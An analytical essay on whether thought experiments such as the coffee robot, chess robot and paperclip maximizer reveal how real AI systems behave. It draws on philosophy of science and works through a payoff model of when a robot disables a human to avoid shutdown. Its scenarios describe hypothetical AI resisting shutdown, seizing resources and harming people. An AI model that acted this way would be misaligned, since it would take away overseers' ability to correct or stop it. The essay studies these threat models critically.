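# What thought experiments about AI shutdown resistance and resource acquisition tell us about real systems

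## The scenarios and what they are used to claim

An AI system resists shutdown when its actions stop or delay people who want to switch it off. It acquires resources when it gains money, computing power, access or materials beyond what its makers gave it. Since the 2000s, several researchers have argued that capable AI systems will tend to do both, almost regardless of their task. They have argued this largely through scenarios, which are short imagined cases, told in ordinary words, in which a machine with a harmless-sounding task does something terrible to accomplish it.

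The off switch is an old safety plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Sixty years later, according to *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), roboticists were telling nervous onlookers that they could always unplug the machine. Several of the scenarios are about why unplugging might fail.

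### Five stories

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro opened *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) with a robot that plays chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, such a robot "will resist being turned off", try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of who gets hurt. Nobody programs it to do this. If it picks its actions by how much good chess they lead to, it will act to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. In the 2013 version, the robot also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. The game was meant to seem harmless. Another speaker at the 2008 conference had lectured on military robots and remarked that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines.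 In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his own lecture, Omohundro (2009) replied that even chess robots could be harmful.

The mathematics machine appeared in print earlier, in the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They credit it to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and report only that he "once suggested" it. A program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might end up taking over all the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job. The damage comes entirely from the machine's need for computing power. Nobody threatens to unplug it, and its task has a natural end, the proof.

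The paperclip maximizer dates from the same year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). In a passage about motives, he writes that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as it can, and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. He later uses the example to warn engineers. A well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal, and the machine starts turning first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom promises only a "cartoonish sketch", and neither passage explains in general terms why the goal of making paperclips would lead a machine to take over a planet. The paper does contain one piece of the later theory, the idea that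 an agent has reason to keep its top goal unchanged, but Bostrom uses it to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly would want to stay friendly.

Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, told the simplest of the five stories. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American in June 2016, he imagined a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. It would have "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He was arguing against the Hollywood idea that machines spontaneously turn evil, and against colleagues who say that people can just switch the machines off. His reasoning, summed up by the slogan "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," is that a machine would wish to survive because it must survive to achieve its purpose, and that this wish is neither innate nor added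 by a programmer.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes a scenario from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads the entire biomedical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because trials on everybody are the fastest way to a cure. The fault lies in the instruction, which sounded noble but left out nearly everything else the person cared about.

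### Goals, agents and rewards

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to a final goal. For the chess robot, winning games is final and staying switched on is instrumental. "Wants" is shorthand here and does not imply feelings. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro described the systems he meant, usually called agents, as ones that try to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to do so. He added that he did not care whether engineers built them from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

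Such an agent needs a way to compare where its actions lead, so researchers usually give it a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or outcome. The agent tries to make its total reward over time large. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the chances that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Many versions also reduce rewards by a fixed fraction for each step of delay, so that coffee now is worth more than coffee in an hour.

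Russell described this version of the coffee robot in a 2019 debate with other AI researchers, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Suppose that delivery is worth 1 and everything else 0, that the human would otherwise stop the robot with probability p, and that pressing the button carries no penalty and takes no time. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better by p, however small p is. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation", and it is correct for this model.

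The AI systems people now use for long tasks look rather different. A language-model agent combines a language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, with software that lets it search the web, run code and work through a task step by step. Auto-GPT, an early example, added internet access and other abilities to ChatGPT (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The user gives such an agent a task in plain English, without a table of rewards. People can dispute whether the agent has a final goal in the sense that the chess robot has one.

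In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized the pattern these stories share into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. He argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of success across many final goals and situations, so "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He also proposes the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips.

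Bostrom's 2012 paper qualifies its claims more than the stories do. An agent may find that more resources aren't worth the effort if it has no easy way to gather them or if it faces equally strong rivals. Even where the thesis applies, Bostrom says, it predicts which means an agent will value, but not exactly what the agent will do to get them. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drives" for these tendencies, because people have excellent instrumental reasons to file their tax returns and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

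### Four uses of a scenario

A story about a coffee robot can be used to illustrate an idea, show that something is possible, predict what a type of system will do, or support an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. These uses depend to very different degrees on facts outside the story.

A scenario needs the least support when it is used only as an illustration. An illustration can be misleading, but it makes little sense to call it false. Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. The example explains what an alien goal would be, and would do so just as well if nobody could ever build the machine. Thorstad cites Russell's cancer machine for a similar purpose, to explain how a stated goal can differ from what people care about.

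A scenario must be coherent to show that something is possible, and one coherent counterexample is enough to refute a sweeping denial. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that some people have argued that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. The coffee robot is a good counterexample because it has a reason to survive even though its makers gave it no survival instinct. Bostrom's remark about what seems perfectly possible and Minsky's "might" are also claims about possibility. The possibility may be only a logical one, though. Bostrom grants in a footnote to his 2012 paper that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

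In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro promises an argument about "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", including all the ones discussed at the conference. He allows that very careful design could prevent the bad behaviour, but he still predicts it in every system designed without such care. Quanta Magazine (2020), in an account of Russell's ideas, also predicts that robots "will try to stop us from switching them off", although Russell's own article described only an incentive to do so.

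When a scenario is used as a prediction, facts about real machines can count against it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of possibilities it searches, so more computing power will never lead it to tactics outside the game. This seems right for ordinary chess programs, and it makes Omohundro's chess robot a poor prediction of their behavior. The robot still works as an illustration, because it was never an ordinary chess program. The objection is also weak when applied to a language-model agent that can run commands on a computer, because the agent's search space includes the outside world. The post also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space.

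The most ambitious use of these scenarios is to support an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Thorstad sets out a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will become feasible to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. Agents that behave as intended will be much harder to build than agents that don't but still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misbehaving agents will seek power over humans, where power broadly means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%.

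The coffee and paperclip scenarios don't appear in any of the six steps, but they are a large part of what makes instrumental convergence feel obvious, and instrumental convergence supports two of the steps, the one about difficulty and the one about power-seeking. In an invented example, a reader gives the power-seeking step a 35% chance and each of the other five a 70% chance, granting the steps before it, which puts the chance of catastrophe at about 6%. A vivid story that persuades the reader to raise the power-seeking step to 70% can double that estimate to about 12%. Bales and colleagues advise treating such arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, rather than to prove it or show that it is very likely, which seems sensible.

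Writers rarely say which of these uses they intend, and a text can move from one to another without a signal. Omohundro's 2013 essay moves from illustration to forecast between two neighbouring sentences. It first uses the chess robot as an illustration, "to develop an intuition" about drives. Some paragraphs later, Omohundro writes that the same reasoning will cause the robot to protect itself against damage and the loss of its resources. The next sentence is about systems in general: "Systems will be motivated to physically harden themselves." Omohundro soon describes such systems exploring space and taking what others own by trade, theft or murder. The forecast rests on a general premise, that rational systems maximize expected utility (they choose whatever gives the best outcome on average, by their own measure), rather than on the robot. A reader convinced by the robot still has no reason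 to believe that premise about any machine that exists.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) sums up the case this way: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, while very smart people continue to dispute it, some of them angrily at his lectures. The nephew and the angry listeners may have heard different claims. As a claim about what a goal gives an agent reason to do, the sentence is hard to dispute. But a listener who takes it as a prediction about the robots engineers will build can reasonably ask how anyone knows it is true.

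Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the debate had relied too much on "informal arguments", so they turned the switch story into a small game with payoffs. In their model, a robot that takes its goal for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has an incentive to leave the switch alone, provided the human is not too irrational. The coffee story depends on an unstated assumption that the robot has no such uncertainty. Do scenarios like these tell us about real systems, or only about the machines in the stories? And does writing them out premise by premise show what they assume?

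## What a thought experiment can teach about the world

Physicists have used thought experiments for centuries, but philosophers of science still disagree about how imagined cases can teach us anything. In an ordinary experiment, people set something up and observe what happens. Einstein instead imagined a physicist trapped in a box in remote space while something outside accelerates the box. By working out what the physicist would see, he arrived at one of the principles behind his general theory of relativity without making a new observation. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), the philosopher John Norton asks where such knowledge of the natural world can come from.

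The coffee robot raises the same puzzle. In 2016, Russell used the story to support a claim about machines that people might build, though he had no such robot to observe.

### A cannonball tied to a musket ball

The favourite example in this debate is Galileo's. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and a character in one of Galileo's dialogues offers a "short and conclusive demonstration" that this can't be right. James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, tells it with a cannonball and a musket ball. As a numbered argument it goes roughly like this:

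1. Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones. (Aristotle's rule)
2. Tying a slower body to a faster one slows the faster one down.
3. A cannonball and a musket ball tied together weigh more than the cannonball alone.
4. So the pair falls faster than the cannonball alone. (From 1 and 3)
5. The musket ball is the slower of the two, so the pair falls more slowly than the cannonball alone. (From 1 and 2)
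6. The pair can't fall both faster and more slowly than the cannonball, so Aristotle's rule is false.
7. Therefore all bodies fall at the same speed.

We can see the contradiction without dropping a ball, but it only shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Logic alone doesn't tell us which one. An Aristotelian could keep Aristotle's rule and deny that a musket ball tied to a cannonball would slow it down, or deny that two balls on a string count as one body with one weight. Most people rightly reject the rule instead.

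The last step is worse, because equal speed doesn't follow from the failure of Aristotle's rule. *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies* (Schrenk, 2004) objects to Brown's inference from that failure to equal speed. *The function and limit of Galileo’s falling bodies thought experiment* (El Skaf, 2018) discusses the premise Norton adds to fill the gap, that the speed of a fall depends only on weight. With that premise the argument works, because a mirror-image argument rules out lighter bodies falling faster, and if only weight could make a difference, all bodies must fall at the same speed.

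For bodies falling through air, the added premise is false. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, imagines someone shaping thin gold leaf into a parachute and tying it to a gold nugget. The parachute slows the nugget, and the pair falls at a speed between those of its two parts. There is no contradiction, because the pair has a different shape from a plain nugget of the same weight. Brown himself points out that cannonballs do land before musket balls when both are dropped from a tower, and that Galileo probably never tried it. Galileo's conclusion is true in a vacuum but not in air, because it depends on a premise that most versions of the story leave out.

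### Norton's view

Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque or narrative form. He makes one claim about justification and another about psychology. The first is that anyone can reconstruct a thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and that belief in its conclusion is justified only as far as the argument supports it. The second is that a person who runs a thought experiment in their head is simply carrying out the argument, perhaps in a shortened form and without noticing some of the premises.

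He bases the claim about justification on the idea that thinking can't produce new facts about nature. It can only transform what people already know, and the only way he knows to do that while preserving truth is by deductive or inductive argument. He also says he has never found a scientific thought experiment that he couldn't reconstruct as an argument, and he invites others to refute him by finding one. He uses "argument" broadly, to include informal reasoning and premises that people have absorbed from experience without putting them into words.

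If the claim about justification is right, the coffee robot story gives people exactly as much reason to expect shutdown resistance as its premises do. The coffee makes no difference to the argument. A conclusion about a real machine needs premises about that machine's planning, knowledge, means, goals and training, and about the drawbacks of resisting. Telling the story provides no evidence for any of them. This would hold even if the psychological claim were false, because the point concerns what justifies a belief rather than how a reader comes to have it.

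Norton tests theories of thought experiments on pairs of cases that lead to opposite conclusions, including a pair about helicopters. In the first case, a rotor that pushes a mass m of air downward each second at speed v produces lift mv. If the rotor's radius doubles, it sweeps four times the area. If its speed of rotation also halves, the air moves at v/2 and the rotor moves 2m of it each second, so the lift is still 2m × v/2 = mv. Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large, motionless rotor that holds up the helicopter. The second case begins with an ordinary rotor at rest, which gives no lift. Doubling its radius any number of times doesn't change that, so an infinitely large rotor at rest gives no lift either.

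At least one of these must be wrong, and Norton wants an explanation that finds the fault inside the thought experiment itself. He thinks such a fault always exists, because at least one of the two arguments must contain a false premise or a bad inference. Here the false premise is that the endless series of turning rotors has a physically possible limit. A motionless rotor can't produce lift because it moves no air.

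AI scenarios often describe a limiting case too. A scenario in which a machine considers every possible plan and picks the best one takes planning and knowledge to their limits and assumes that thinking uses no time or computing power. What is true of that machine may also be true of a merely very good planner, but this is a further premise that needs its own support.

An opposite to the coffee robot is also easy to find. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is unsure whether the coffee is a good idea can treat a hand reaching for the switch as a sign that it isn't, so the robot has a reason to let itself be switched off. The two stories have different premises about what the robot wants and knows. Telling either story more vividly won't show which premise is true of the robots engineers will build.

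Norton has a further argument, which doesn't depend on his view that all knowledge of nature comes from experience. Supporters of nearly every scientific theory, true or false, have found thought experiments in its favour, so the method has no record of success that would justify trusting it blindly. If people can still use it reliably, they must be able to recognise good thought experiments from the text alone. He thinks they recognise a form of argument, a template that preserves truth whatever its content. This can't be the whole test, since bad thought experiments are arguments too. The premises must also be true, and checking them usually requires observing the world.

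### Insight and imagination

Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, give people a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on experience. He points out that no new data came in between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's. Galileo's result isn't a truth of logic either, because bodies could have fallen according to their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. Galileo's argument would fail in such a world, since tying two red things together doesn't make anything redder. But the argument works for any property that adds up when bodies are joined, such as weight or volume, and Brown argues that this result is too general to have come from experience.

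To explain how such knowledge could be possible, Brown borrows an idea from the logician Kurt Gödel, who thought that mathematicians have something like a perception of abstract objects. Brown suggests that a thinker can sometimes perceive a law of nature in a similar way. He grants that this perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

Norton doubts that there is a realm of abstract laws to perceive, but his more practical reply is that nobody could tell when such perception was working. People learn early when to distrust their eyes, for instance in weak light or with one eye covered, but nobody has learned when to distrust a perception of laws.

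*On Thought Experiments* (2004) adds a case designed to cause trouble. Somebody cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that the rod fits exactly. In space, the rod glides towards the slot at an angle while staying parallel to it. According to special relativity, moving things shrink in their direction of motion. Seen from the plate, the rod is shorter than the slot and passes through. Seen from the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so the rod can't get through. Both can't be true, so the natural conclusion is that moving things don't really shrink.

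That conclusion is wrong because it assumes that the rod and the slot are parallel in both frames of reference. Relativity implies that they are tilted relative to each other in the rod's frame, which lets the rod pass through the shorter slot. The thought experiment misleads people even though it seems to do what Brown's special cases are supposed to do, which is to destroy one theory and put another in its place. Norton can explain why it misleads by identifying the false premise, and if Brown identifies the same premise, he is giving Norton's explanation.

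The colour example arguably helps Norton as well. If the speed at which bodies fall could have depended on their colour, then anyone who concludes that they all fall at the same rate must already have ruled colour out, and it is hard to see how they could have done so except by experience.

Brown's view is little help with AI, even if it is right. He claims direct insight only in a few cases, and only into mathematics and the laws of nature. Whether a household robot protects its switch depends on how somebody built it. The general idea that staying on is useful for many different goals is a better candidate for insight, but people can support it by ordinary argument.

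The philosophers Tamar Szabó Gendler and Nancy Nersessian defend a position between Norton's and Brown's. Gendler (1998), in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment*, argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify conclusions that a plain argument from the same information would not. Her later paper *Thought Experiments Rethought* (2004) compares this to observation. A mental image can help produce a new belief about the world, and the process, though fallible, may in some contexts be reliable enough to justify that belief. On Nersessian's account, thought experimenters build and work with a mental model of a situation. Binini, Huemer and Molinari group the two views together and connect them with the physicist Ernst Mach, who held that people have a store of "instinctive" experience that no theory has organised.

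People can often tell whether a sofa will go round the bend in a staircase by picturing it, though few of them could write down the geometry. Brown retells one of Mach's favourite examples from physics, in which a chain lies over the top of a frictionless wedge, with its two ends hanging down slopes of different steepness. It is hard to tell whether the chain will slide. But if links were added underneath to join the ends into a loop, a chain that slid at all would have to go on sliding for ever, and people feel sure that this doesn't happen. So the loop stays still, and the original chain must have been in balance too. Mach attributes people's confidence to a lifetime of experience with physical objects.

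Norton replies that imagery alone can't justify the conclusion. He imagines an electric motor turning a generator, whose current runs back to the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows power left over. The picture is clear, but such a machine would violate conservation of energy. He has more sympathy for mental models. Someone who knows that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right of it can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. This is reliable because the template of three objects in a row matches how space works. But a reliable template with slots for particular things is what Norton means by a logic in the broadest sense, so he counts this as argument too. *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment* agrees with him about Galileo's case and holds that it reduces to a plain argument.

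If "argument" is defined that broadly, the dispute is partly about what the word means, but one real difference remains. On Gendler's and Nersessian's accounts, someone may be justified in believing the result of a thought experiment without being able to state its premises. That would help defenders of the AI scenarios if the people imagining them have the right experience.

### Experience of falling and experience of agents

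Galileo's readers had been dropping, throwing and carrying things since they were babies. In *What is experimental about thought experiments*, Gooding stresses how much Galileo's thought experiments drew on the world as his contemporaries knew it. Russell's readers had no such experience with robots that pursue a goal, know about their own off switch and can interfere with it.

Readers of Russell's thought experiment know from experience that people and animals usually fight hard to stay alive. This tendency evolved, and people in danger act on it without first reasoning that death would keep them from finishing a task. Russell's robot has no built-in wish to survive, but readers who find its resistance obvious may be relying on what they know about creatures that have one.

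The same readers had also spent years switching off kettles, televisions and computers, none of which resisted. This supports the opposite intuition, that there is nothing to worry about because anyone can switch the machine off. Neither kind of experience involves artificial agents that can plan. If imagining is only as good as the experience behind it, both intuitions deserve little weight, including the sceptic's feeling that a machine could never care about being switched off.

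Language-model agents are starting to change this. Someone who works with them every day learns how they behave when an instruction is vague or a task goes wrong, although ordinary work seldom shows how they behave when somebody tries to shut them down. For Norton, premises can also come from sources other than gut feeling. Engineers can supply them by describing how they train a system, and experimenters by testing it.

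### Steinhardt's third anchor

AI researchers have had their own version of this debate. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) proposes predicting what future AI systems will be like by using "anchors", which are classes of things broadly similar to those systems.

The obvious anchor is current systems. Steinhardt thinks they are a good place to start but not enough, because AI models have gained new abilities just by getting bigger, and a forecaster who extends existing trends will miss such changes. His second anchor is humans. In 2022 people were much better than AI systems at using tools, learning quickly from a textbook and planning over months, so it was reasonable to expect future systems to catch up. But people who use this anchor may be tempted to treat machines as if they were human, and Steinhardt says that way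 of thinking has a mixed record at best.

Thought experiments are the third anchor. In the one he discusses most, we imagine that an AI system is a perfect optimizer and work out what it would do, which is how he understands Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. He says that this method would correctly predict that language models repeat common falsehoods, because a model trained to produce probable text has no reason of its own to be truthful. It would also predict that powerful AI systems tend to seek power, since power is useful for many goals. Researchers had already found that language models repeat falsehoods, and it is easier to say afterwards that a method would have predicted a result than to predict it. Power-seeking by powerful neural networks was still a forecast when he wrote.

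Steinhardt particularly likes another thought experiment. Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers a little at a time, but a model can also learn much faster from the text in front of it while it works. If most of an agent's learning came to happen in this faster way, the developers' training might control its behaviour less, and whatever drives the agent happens to have might control it more. This change could be sudden. A reader can dispute a specific claim in this argument, such as the claim that an agent's drives would escape the influence of its training, whereas the story about paperclips makes such a claim harder to find.

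He admits that the perfect optimizer leaves out most of what researchers know about neural networks, such as that they often generalize in natural ways, that people can partly inspect their internals, and that training changes them smoothly. This can make the predictions too loose, and he thinks it makes researchers who rely on the method too pessimistic. In his view, thought experiments can point to big problems but are poor guides to the details engineers need. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. Later ones describe machines in terms of "goals" and "objectives", and he doubts that these concepts will fit real systems so neatly.

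In a follow-up post, *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt weights the anchors, giving 4 to current systems, 3 to complex systems as a general class (such as economies and ecosystems), 2 to thought experiments and 0.3 to humans. He could accept twice as much weight on thought experiments as on current systems, but not a ratio of five to one in either direction. If one of the top three anchors suggests a hypothesis that he can't strongly rule out after an hour's thought, he gives it at least a 30% chance of eventually getting support from the other two. One commenter objected that weights make little sense without a particular question, because future systems will probably resemble humans in some respects and not in others. Steinhardt partly agreed, but defended the numbers as a quick way to reveal hidden disagreements.

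The commenter has a point, and Norton's view suggests another problem with the weights. Observations of current systems can give a forecaster new facts, but a thought experiment can only show the consequences of what people already believe or are willing to suppose. It is therefore odd to weigh the two against each other as if they provided the same kind of evidence. Thought experiments are still useful, because people often fail to notice what follows from their own beliefs. Steinhardt asks for more thought experiments "with clearly stated assumptions", with their consequences worked out in detail and connected to present research, a request that fits Norton's view.

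### Garfinkel's complaint and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is less impressed by the scenarios. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) summarise his view in their introduction to a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. They write that most arguments that AI could cause an existential accident rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as goals and general intelligence, and on "toy thought experiments", and that he doesn't think it's clear that people should treat these as strong evidence. Garfinkel makes a more exact criticism himself in the interview.

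Garfinkel criticises the argument that because most of the possible ways to build an advanced AI would give it some dangerous property, the AI that people build will probably have that property. He compares this to counting the ways an aeroplane's windows could be open or closed. With a hundred windows there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and every window is closed in only one of them, yet nobody concludes that airlines will fly with open windows. In his second example, most of the preferences a person could have about the matter in a room would involve tearing everything in it apart, yet human evolution didn't give him such preferences. He argues that to predict a technology, people need to ask what process will produce it and whether that process favours harmless designs.

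This works like one of Norton's opposing pairs. The aeroplane argument has the same form as the argument about AI, but its conclusion is plainly false, so the form isn't reliable as it stands. It needs a further premise, that the design process doesn't favour the harmless cases, and aircraft builders do favour them. A defender of the scenarios can reply that an open window is easy to see, but nobody can tell what a trained AI model will pursue just by looking at it. That reply is fair, but it is about how people build and check AI systems, and counting possible designs doesn't support it.

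Garfinkel also expects AI abilities to grow fairly gradually. If they do, competent systems should fail in smaller ways before any system is powerful enough to fail disastrously, and people would get some of the experience with artificial agents that the scenarios' first readers lacked.

The published replies mostly deal with other matters. After the interview, Garfinkel took questions on an online forum, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to a slide that seemed to suggest nobody had noticed the problems with the classic arguments. Dai had written about several of these problems himself, and he was pessimistic about AI for reasons the classic arguments mostly didn't capture. Garfinkel answered that he hadn't meant to imply this, and said Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had published good critiques more than a decade before.

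*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* introduces two video talks for a reading group. Its main complaint is that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises don't appear in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* or in the other classic text he discusses. It also objects to the interview format, because people speak less precisely than they write and a conversation lacks exact references. Lempel, who conducted the interview, responded by pointing to slides and drafts in which Garfinkel had written out some of his case. Garfinkel's critic had seen them but set them aside early on, and conceded that this might have been a mistake.

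The complaint about sources, if it is right, matters for judging Bostrom, but it doesn't make toy examples stronger evidence, and neither reply argues that they are strong evidence. Garfinkel doesn't treat a weak argument for danger as proof of safety, and he still thinks that working on AI is among the best ways to improve the long-term future. He regrets that, in the years just after *Superintelligence* came out, people didn't put more effort into criticising the classic arguments and restating them for machine learning, in which developers train a system instead of writing its goals in by hand.

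## The coffee robot rewritten as an explicit argument

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion in which several prominent AI researchers argued about the coffee robot. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist at Facebook, had shared an opinion piece in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. Russell answered with his toy coffee problem, in which the robot disables the human if there is any chance, "however small", that it will be switched off. He wrote that nobody could rebut this, because it was simple mathematics.

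LeCun replied that he understood the observation but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that designers can add safeguard terms to a machine's objective, and add more when it misbehaves in ways they didn't foresee. He compared these safeguards to the brakes carmakers fit to cars, which would kill people without them. He also pointed out that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

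Russell thought people were already leaving out the safeguards. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun saw the same episode as ordinary engineering, in which people notice a bad effect and correct it. But people can correct a machine's objective later only if the machine doesn't prevent it, and a robot that resists being switched off might resist having its objective changed for the same reason. LeCun suggested that their real disagreement might be about how likely people are to accidentally build a powerful system with a bad objective that nobody can modify.

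Zador questioned whether disabling the human was the robot's best plan. He argued that people would retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that he had shown what was optimal in the problem as he defined it, and that Zador was changing the problem. He added that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. The forcefield is a good answer to the claim that the robot would kill people, but it is still a form of shutdown resistance.

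Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of badly chosen objectives, while Russell was not. Nobody had argued for that figure. Zador guessed that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy. Checking this would require describing the machine's surroundings and the range of goals it might have, then working out how often disabling people is the best plan. Later theorems that count reward functions are attempts at something like this. Even a complete count would not show whether training produces machines that find and follow the best plan.

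### The price of disabling a human

As in the earlier model, the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off before delivery with probability p. In this version, disabling the human reduces the robot's payoff by c, which covers time, energy and danger. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 − c if it disables the human, so it does better by disabling the human whenever p is greater than c.

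If p is 0.05 and c is 0.01, leaving the human alone is worth 0.95 and disabling them is worth 0.99, so the robot disables the human. If p is only 0.005, leaving the human alone is worth 0.995, so the robot does that instead. Russell's "however small" is true only if disabling the human has no downside for the robot, as in his version.

If disabling the human takes one step and the robot values coffee 1% less for each step it waits, the delay alone makes c equal to 0.01. The risk of retaliation, which Zador raises, also belongs in c. If one attack in ten leads other people to destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, attacking is worth at most 0.90, so a robot with a 5% risk of shutdown does better by leaving the human alone.

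LeCun's safeguard adds a penalty w for disabling the human, where w is the weight the robot's objective gives to obedience. If w is 0.05, disabling the human is worth 1 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.94, which is less than the 0.95 for leaving the human alone, so the robot obeys. In general, it disables the human only if p is greater than c + w.

The safeguard works here, but only by a small margin. If the coffee is worth 2 instead of 1, leaving the human alone is worth 1.90 and disabling the human is worth 1.94, so the robot disables the human again. A fixed penalty can stop working when more is at stake, and designers may not know in advance how much will be at stake. LeCun's point about delivery also fits the model. Once the robot has delivered its only cup, it gains nothing by disabling anyone, so even the smallest penalty is enough to stop it. A robot with the open-ended job of keeping an office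 supplied with coffee never reaches that point.

### Six premises

Applied to real machines, the argument looks like this:

1. **Planning.** The agent chooses its actions by comparing their likely consequences for its goals.
2. **Knowledge.** It knows that people can shut it down and that it would then achieve less.
3. **Means.** It can do something that makes shutdown less likely.
4. **Cost.** Doing so costs the agent less than it gains.
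5. **Goal.** Its goals give obedience too little weight to change the result.
6. **Training.** The methods that developers actually use produce agents that fit the first five premises.
7. So developers who use these methods will produce agents that resist shutdown.

The mathematics covers the step from the first five premises to resistance. If an agent plans, knows about shutdown and can prevent it, and if p is greater than c + w, then preventing shutdown is its best choice. Russell was right that facts about robots can't refute this step. But all six premises are empirical claims about real systems and their surroundings. The comparison in the cost premise is simple arithmetic, but the value of c depends on things like locks and guards.

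*The shutdown problem*, a paper by the philosopher Thornley (2024), compares DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero with an imagined agent called Robot. MuZero has no information that people can switch it off and no way to stop them, so its preferences don't affect whether it shuts down. Robot has both, so whether it shuts down depends partly on its preferences. Thornley points out that developers are connecting AI agents to web browsers, robot limbs and channels for talking to people. Each of these connections could make the means premise true of an agent.

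The planning premise is harder to judge. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, because developers trained a system in advance and it then did its task "with no regards to the objective". This objection is weaker now that language-model agents carry out long tasks with much more freedom. But an agent can plan a long task without considering its own shutdown the way the coffee robot does, and even an agent that recognizes that staying on would be useful may not try to stay on.

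Whether the goal premise is true depends on all of an agent's goals. A household robot may aim to make coffee, keep its owner comfortable and follow instructions. Staying on could help it make coffee but interfere with following instructions. In the discussion, LeCun and fellow AI researcher Francesca Rossi thought it would be odd to build a machine that could kill people without also giving it other priorities. Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many exceptions for designers to write each one into the objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough. This is partly a disagreement about the training premise, because designers' good intentions don't determine what training will produce.

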